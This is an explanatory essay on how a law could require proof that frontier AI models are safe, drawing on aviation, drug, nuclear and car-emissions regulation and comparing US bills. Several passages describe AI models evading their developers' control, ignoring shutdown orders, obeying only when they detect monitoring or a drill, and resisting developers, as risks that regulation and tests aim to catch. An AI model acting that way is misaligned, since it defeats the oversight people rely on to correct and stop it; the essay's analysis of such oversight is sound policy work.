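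A company can rate a risk as low for different reasons. In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, from arguments that safeguards would stop the model or that people can trust it. An inability argument no longer holds once the company trains a model that is capable enough. The company then has to rely on its safeguards and on having trained the model to behave well.

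A rating of "low" also doesn't specify whether the risk is below one in 100 million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. If a company added a figure based on its staff's intuition, the figure would make the claim look more precise without adding any evidence.

In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute's directors addressed what happens once AI systems become capable of serious harm (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reports. They added that current safety techniques "have significant limitations".

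They conclude that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but tests of today's models cannot settle the question. The rule of three cannot help here, because every trial must involve the system whose failure rate people want to know. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is similarly doubtful. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

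Outside reviewers also need access to the models. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that this does not guarantee access before release.

### How aviation reaches one in a billion

People fly every day on airliners that nobody has tested for three billion hours. Aviation can do without such long tests because engineers combine shorter ones with design rules and long experience.

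Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which can move the control surfaces, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can establish that rate with about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, spread over many units. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is.

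The calculation can still go wrong when failures share a cause. In 1989 part of an engine broke up on a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The crash at Sioux City, Iowa, killed 112 people. Engineers could see afterward what had connected the failures, because hydraulic pipes have physical locations, and they could then protect the pipes. But nobody can tell which mistakes two neural networks share by looking at their weights.

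Aviation regulators don't accept a failure rate from tests as sufficient evidence that critical software is safe. They also require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to test every condition that can affect a decision in the code. Developers can't do this tracing for a frontier model, because it has no lines of code that fulfil a requirement like "do not deceive the user."

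Seth and Sankarapu respond similarly to the comparison with aviation. Engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, and physics limits the conditions in which it flies. They argue that frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. A company could create some by restricting what a system may do, as the payment cap does for the invoice agent. The system's safety case would then be much closer to an aircraft's.

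Of the kinds of evidence used in aviation, AI developers can collect experience in use the fastest. A model used a million times a day has 365 million uses in a year. If none led to a certain kind of failure, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure below one in 100 million uses. That would be strong evidence about failures that people notice, as long as the model and its users stayed much the same. But developers replace their models every few months, and each new model starts with no record of use.

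A period without failure is also weak evidence about a much longer future. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if people know nothing else about a system's failure rate, such a period gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will be free of failure. A month without failure would give about even odds for the next month, but much lower odds for the next ten years.

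A developer can release a model in stages, first to 1,000 users, then to 10,000, and so on, expanding access only while its record stays good. Early failures then harm fewer people. This works for mistakes that people can notice and survive, such as incorrect payments. It would not help if the first failure were a catastrophe, or if the developer had published the weights and could no longer withdraw the model.

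## What a law requiring proof of safety would have to specify

A developer that releases a model in stages decides for itself when the model's safety record is good enough. A law requiring proof of safety would give that decision to someone else. It would have to specify which systems it covers, which harms count, who must prove what and to what standard, who judges the evidence and at what stage, and what happens when the evidence doesn't meet the standard.

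The burden of proof determines who must show that a system is safe or dangerous, and who loses if neither side can. Suppose a law tolerates a one-in-100,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe in a year, and experts can say only that the chance is between one in 1,000 and one in ten million. The developer cannot show that the model is within the limit, and the government cannot show that it is over. On this evidence, the model stays off the market if the developer has the burden and goes on sale if the government does. With frontier models, the evidence would often be this inconclusive, so who carries the burden may matter more than the numerical limit.

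### The proposals so far

The most detailed answers come from the United States. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. They compare it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

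Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a different bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

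Two further proposals come from outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers make a positive case that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator.

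| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Who judges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | a published report on the model | private verifiers with a government licence; the commerce secretary in an emergency | in committee; revised version from Trahan |
| Risk Evaluation Act | participation in government tests | Department of Energy | introduced in 2025 |
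| MONITOR Act | government approval | Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | compliance with government safety standards | government evaluators inside the companies | discussion draft |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | independent safety tests | independent testers | published on 4 December |
| Affirmative safety | a case that each risk is below its limit | a regulator | academic proposal |

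OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June, but it has no force until legislators take it up. The bills before Congress will lapse in January, as will the superintelligence ban. Members are already planning AI legislation for the next Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Which systems and which harms

The July version of the FRONTIER Act bases developers' duties on their computing power, revenue and AI spending. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending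 would have to hire a verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

A company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company with $4 billion in revenue could train a model as capable as its larger rivals' models, and no verifier would have to assess it. The computing threshold may also be too high already, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power. The July version would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

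The same bill covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that carried out 2,000 frauds of $1 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but this would not count as a catastrophe under the bill because each fraud is a separate incident.

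Wasil and colleagues include slower and more diffuse harms, such as an extreme concentration of power or an economic shock from automation. They suggest illustrative risk limits of one in 1,000 for each of these and one in 100,000 for biological weapons or a widespread loss of control.

A drafter would also have to specify what each limit applies to, such as a single model or the whole industry. Suppose every model is allowed a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a loss of control, and five companies each release ten models a year. Those 50 models could bring the total risk to about one in 2,000 a year, or 1% over two decades. If the limit applied to the whole industry instead, the regulator would have to divide it among competitors, and each new company would reduce the share left for the others.

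### Who has to show it, and how convincingly

A law requiring proof of safety would have to specify what happens if the regulator does nothing, as American drug law shows. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

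In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the review period, after which approval would have been automatic. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because the company never got approval. Kelsey's persistence had made up for a weakness in the law, and in 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs work.

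An applicant for an American reactor licence also carries the burden of proof. Neither reactor licensing nor drug approval requires certainty. A reactor licence requires "reasonable assurance" that the public will have adequate protection, and regulators can approve a drug with serious side effects if its benefits outweigh them.

The FRONTIER Act would also have verifiers judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, half the expected benefit, so the model would pass. Under the limits Wasil and colleagues suggest, a 1% chance of a widespread loss of control would be a thousand times too high, whatever the benefits.

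Weighing benefits against risks makes more sense for drugs than for AI models. A cancer patient offered a dangerous treatment might be cured by it and can refuse it. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would also harm people who never used the model and had no say in its release.

The bill's burden of proof depends on the situation. In ordinary times, the largest developers must give a verifier the information it needs to assess them. The July version would fine a developer for failing to hire a verifier or respond to its report, but it does not itself make a bad report a reason to withhold a model. The department could write rules that require some corrections.

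To stop a model, the commerce secretary would have to find that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The model in the example, whose risk nobody can narrow down, would therefore probably stay in use.

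That burden may be lighter than it looks, because the secretary can choose the hearing officer. A developer could then challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the judge could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as its being arbitrary or unlawful.

The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) put the burden of proof on developers more consistently. It recommended licensing the most advanced general-purpose systems and requiring each developer to prove that its system was suitable for release.

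### Who judges, and at what stage

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to counter this. The government would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequately protected models, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

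The SAFE AI Act would have government staff run the tests instead. They would have less reason to please a developer, but the government would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more. According to Stan, the Senate negotiators disagreed mainly over who would run the tests.

A law that applies only at release would not have covered the July break-in, which involved a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. The Risk Evaluation Act has this gap, because it forbids developers to release an advanced system unless they take part in the government's programme. It also requires only participation, so a developer could do badly on the tests and release the model anyway. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take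 effect only after 18 months.

If the law required proof even earlier, before training, a regulator could judge only the training plan, because nobody can prove anything about a model's weights before they exist.

The US Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice in 1956. It let a company start building a new type of reactor near Detroit, although its expert advisers thought they had too little information to be confident it would be safe there. Trade unions sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could wait to decide whether the reactor was safe until the company applied to run it. Justice William Douglas objected that once a company had invested millions, momentum would be on the applicant's side. The commission granted an operating licence, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

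A regulator that first saw a model after a billion-dollar training run would be under the same pressure. Checks at several stages would reduce it, as they do for drugs. Companies need permission to test a drug on people, and then separate permission to sell it. For AI, the testing rules themselves would have to be strict, because developers must run a model to gather evidence about it. OpenAI was running a model for this purpose in July.

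### How one word changes a clause

The standard of proof can depend on a single word. Consider this clause:

> A developer may not use a frontier model, or let others use it, unless the developer has shown that the model will *provably* obey an order to shut down.

The law would have to define "provably", because without a definition the clause could amount to a ban on frontier models or a formality. If the word refers to mathematical proof, a developer needs a theorem that covers every situation the model might encounter. Nobody has such a theorem for any frontier model, so even the most careful developer would fail. But a company's lawyers would argue that the word means proof in the legal sense, and a court might agree.

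If the law said "demonstrably" instead of "provably", the developer could bring test results. But a single successful shutdown might count as a demonstration, so the clause would need a numerical threshold. It could require 95% confidence that the model ignores fewer than one shutdown order in 10,000. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 drills without a failure. Ten machines each running one drill a minute could finish in about two days.

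| Wording | What the developer must produce | Who could comply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the model will provably obey | a theorem about the model's behaviour in every situation | no frontier developer |
| the model will demonstrably obey, in at least 9,999 cases out of 10,000 | 30,000 clean drills | any developer whose model obeys in drills |
| the control software will provably send the model no more work after a stop order | a machine-checked proof about ordinary code | developers that run the model on their own servers |

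Even with the word "demonstrably", the clause would allow a model that obeys only because it detects that it is in a drill, or one whose weights the developer later publishes.

A regulator could ask for evidence that a developer can tell whether a model is obedient or only pretending to be. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the developer's inspection tools on a set of models that behave identically, perhaps 100, of which an unknown number follow instructions only when they appear to be monitored. If the tools identify the right ones, their results on the real model deserve more weight. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from inside a network that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for its safety. The test would also show only that the tools can find the kinds of deception that researchers know how to create.

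The Senate negotiators' standard of reasonable steps was even weaker, because a company with a dangerous model could meet it if nobody knew of better precautions.

### If nobody can give the proof

A law that demands a mathematical proof of a frontier model's safety would therefore effectively ban such models, at least for now. Many supporters would accept that. They argue that a developer who cannot show that a system is safe should delay it, and that the delay will give the developer a strong reason to fund the missing research. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, yet few people consider drug law a ban on medicine.

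The comparison with drugs is weaker than it sounds, because one in ten drugs does pass. A company that tests its drug more carefully than its rivals has a better chance of selling it. If no AI developer can pass, a developer that halves its model's risk gains nothing, and the law gives it a reason to lobby for repeal as well as to do research.

Critics object that a ban would stop useful AI along with the dangerous kind. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines reaching Americans each year. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, but delaying a useful drug clearly can kill patients, and they are harder to identify than the people a bad drug harms. Nuclear power is another cautionary example, since American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. High interest rates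 and slower growth in electricity demand were important reasons, but changing safety rules also raised costs. Some of the power those reactors would have supplied came instead from coal plants, whose pollution killed people.

The losses from a ban on AI would depend mainly on which systems it covered. A ban on every frontier model would take away tools that hospitals and businesses already use, while a ban only on models more capable than those on the market would deprive them of future improvements. Giving up those improvements would be a large sacrifice to avoid a small risk from an ordinary product, but a small one to avoid a risk anywhere near the 10% that Hubinger gives.

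Critics also fear that a ban would favour rivals abroad. A sales licence can bind foreign companies too, as drug approval does, so it need not disadvantage American companies in their own market. But it would not stop another government from building a system for its own use.

The critics' third objection is that an impossible standard encourages developers to comply only on paper. A developer could prove something easy, such as that its model never outputs a certain sentence, and call the result a safety proof. A regulator under pressure to approve something might accept it. This is the most serious objection to the word "provably", because the public would get neither a ban nor a safe system.

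Legislators who want a ban could avoid this by proposing one openly, as Sanders and Casar do for superintelligence. The law could then include conditions for lifting the ban, and voters could judge whether the danger justifies it.

### Forcing companies to invent

Congress could choose a middle course between a ban and a standard that companies already meet, by setting a standard just beyond their reach and giving them a deadline to meet it. Lawyers call this a technology-forcing standard. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set limits that no mass-produced car could meet at the time. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later.

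The law allowed a one-year delay if a company had tried in good faith and could show that the technology was not available. When carmakers asked for the delay in 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency refused. A federal appeals court told it to reconsider. The judges agreed that the companies carried the burden of proof, but they thought that wrongly refusing a delay, which could shut down much of the car industry, would be worse than wrongly granting one, which would mean somewhat dirtier air for a while. The agency then granted the year, and further delays followed.

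Most new American cars nevertheless had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The converters use precious metals to turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins them, so their adoption also hastened the end of leaded petrol. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original level became compulsory only from 1994. Honda had met the 1975 limits in government tests by early 1973, using a small car with a redesigned engine and no converter. That weakened the American companies' claim that the limits were impossible to meet, and it shows that a strict standard can help whichever competitor takes it seriously.

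AI resembles this case in some ways. A few rich companies dominate the industry, and they spend far more on making models capable than on making them safe. A deadline that threatened their sales would probably change that.

When Congress set limits on car emissions, it could state them in grams per mile, and an inspector could measure emissions at the exhaust pipe. Chemists already knew how a catalyst could clean exhaust gases, so the remaining work was to make one durable and affordable. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI model would resist its developer when resistance could succeed, or an established method for preventing such resistance in systems much more capable than today's.

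Even a good measurement can fail if the product can detect the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A model might learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, and investigators could not find the behaviour by looking for a line of code.

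Technology-forcing would work best for the parts of AI safety that inspectors can measure. A law could require developers to be able to stop every copy of a model within a minute, and later within ten seconds. Each year it could lower the share of planted errors that their monitoring may miss, or raise the share of their control software that must have a machine-checked proof. Companies might miss some of these deadlines, as the carmakers did, and still make their systems much safer than they would have without them.

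A drafter would also have to decide which models may stay in use when a deadline passes. Carmakers could keep selling cars that met weaker interim limits, which meant a few more years of smog. Developers could similarly keep selling models no more capable than those already in wide use. For a more capable model that might cause a catastrophe, the comparison the judges made in 1973 favors refusing an extension, because waiting delays some benefits, while a wrongly granted extension could do irreversible harm.
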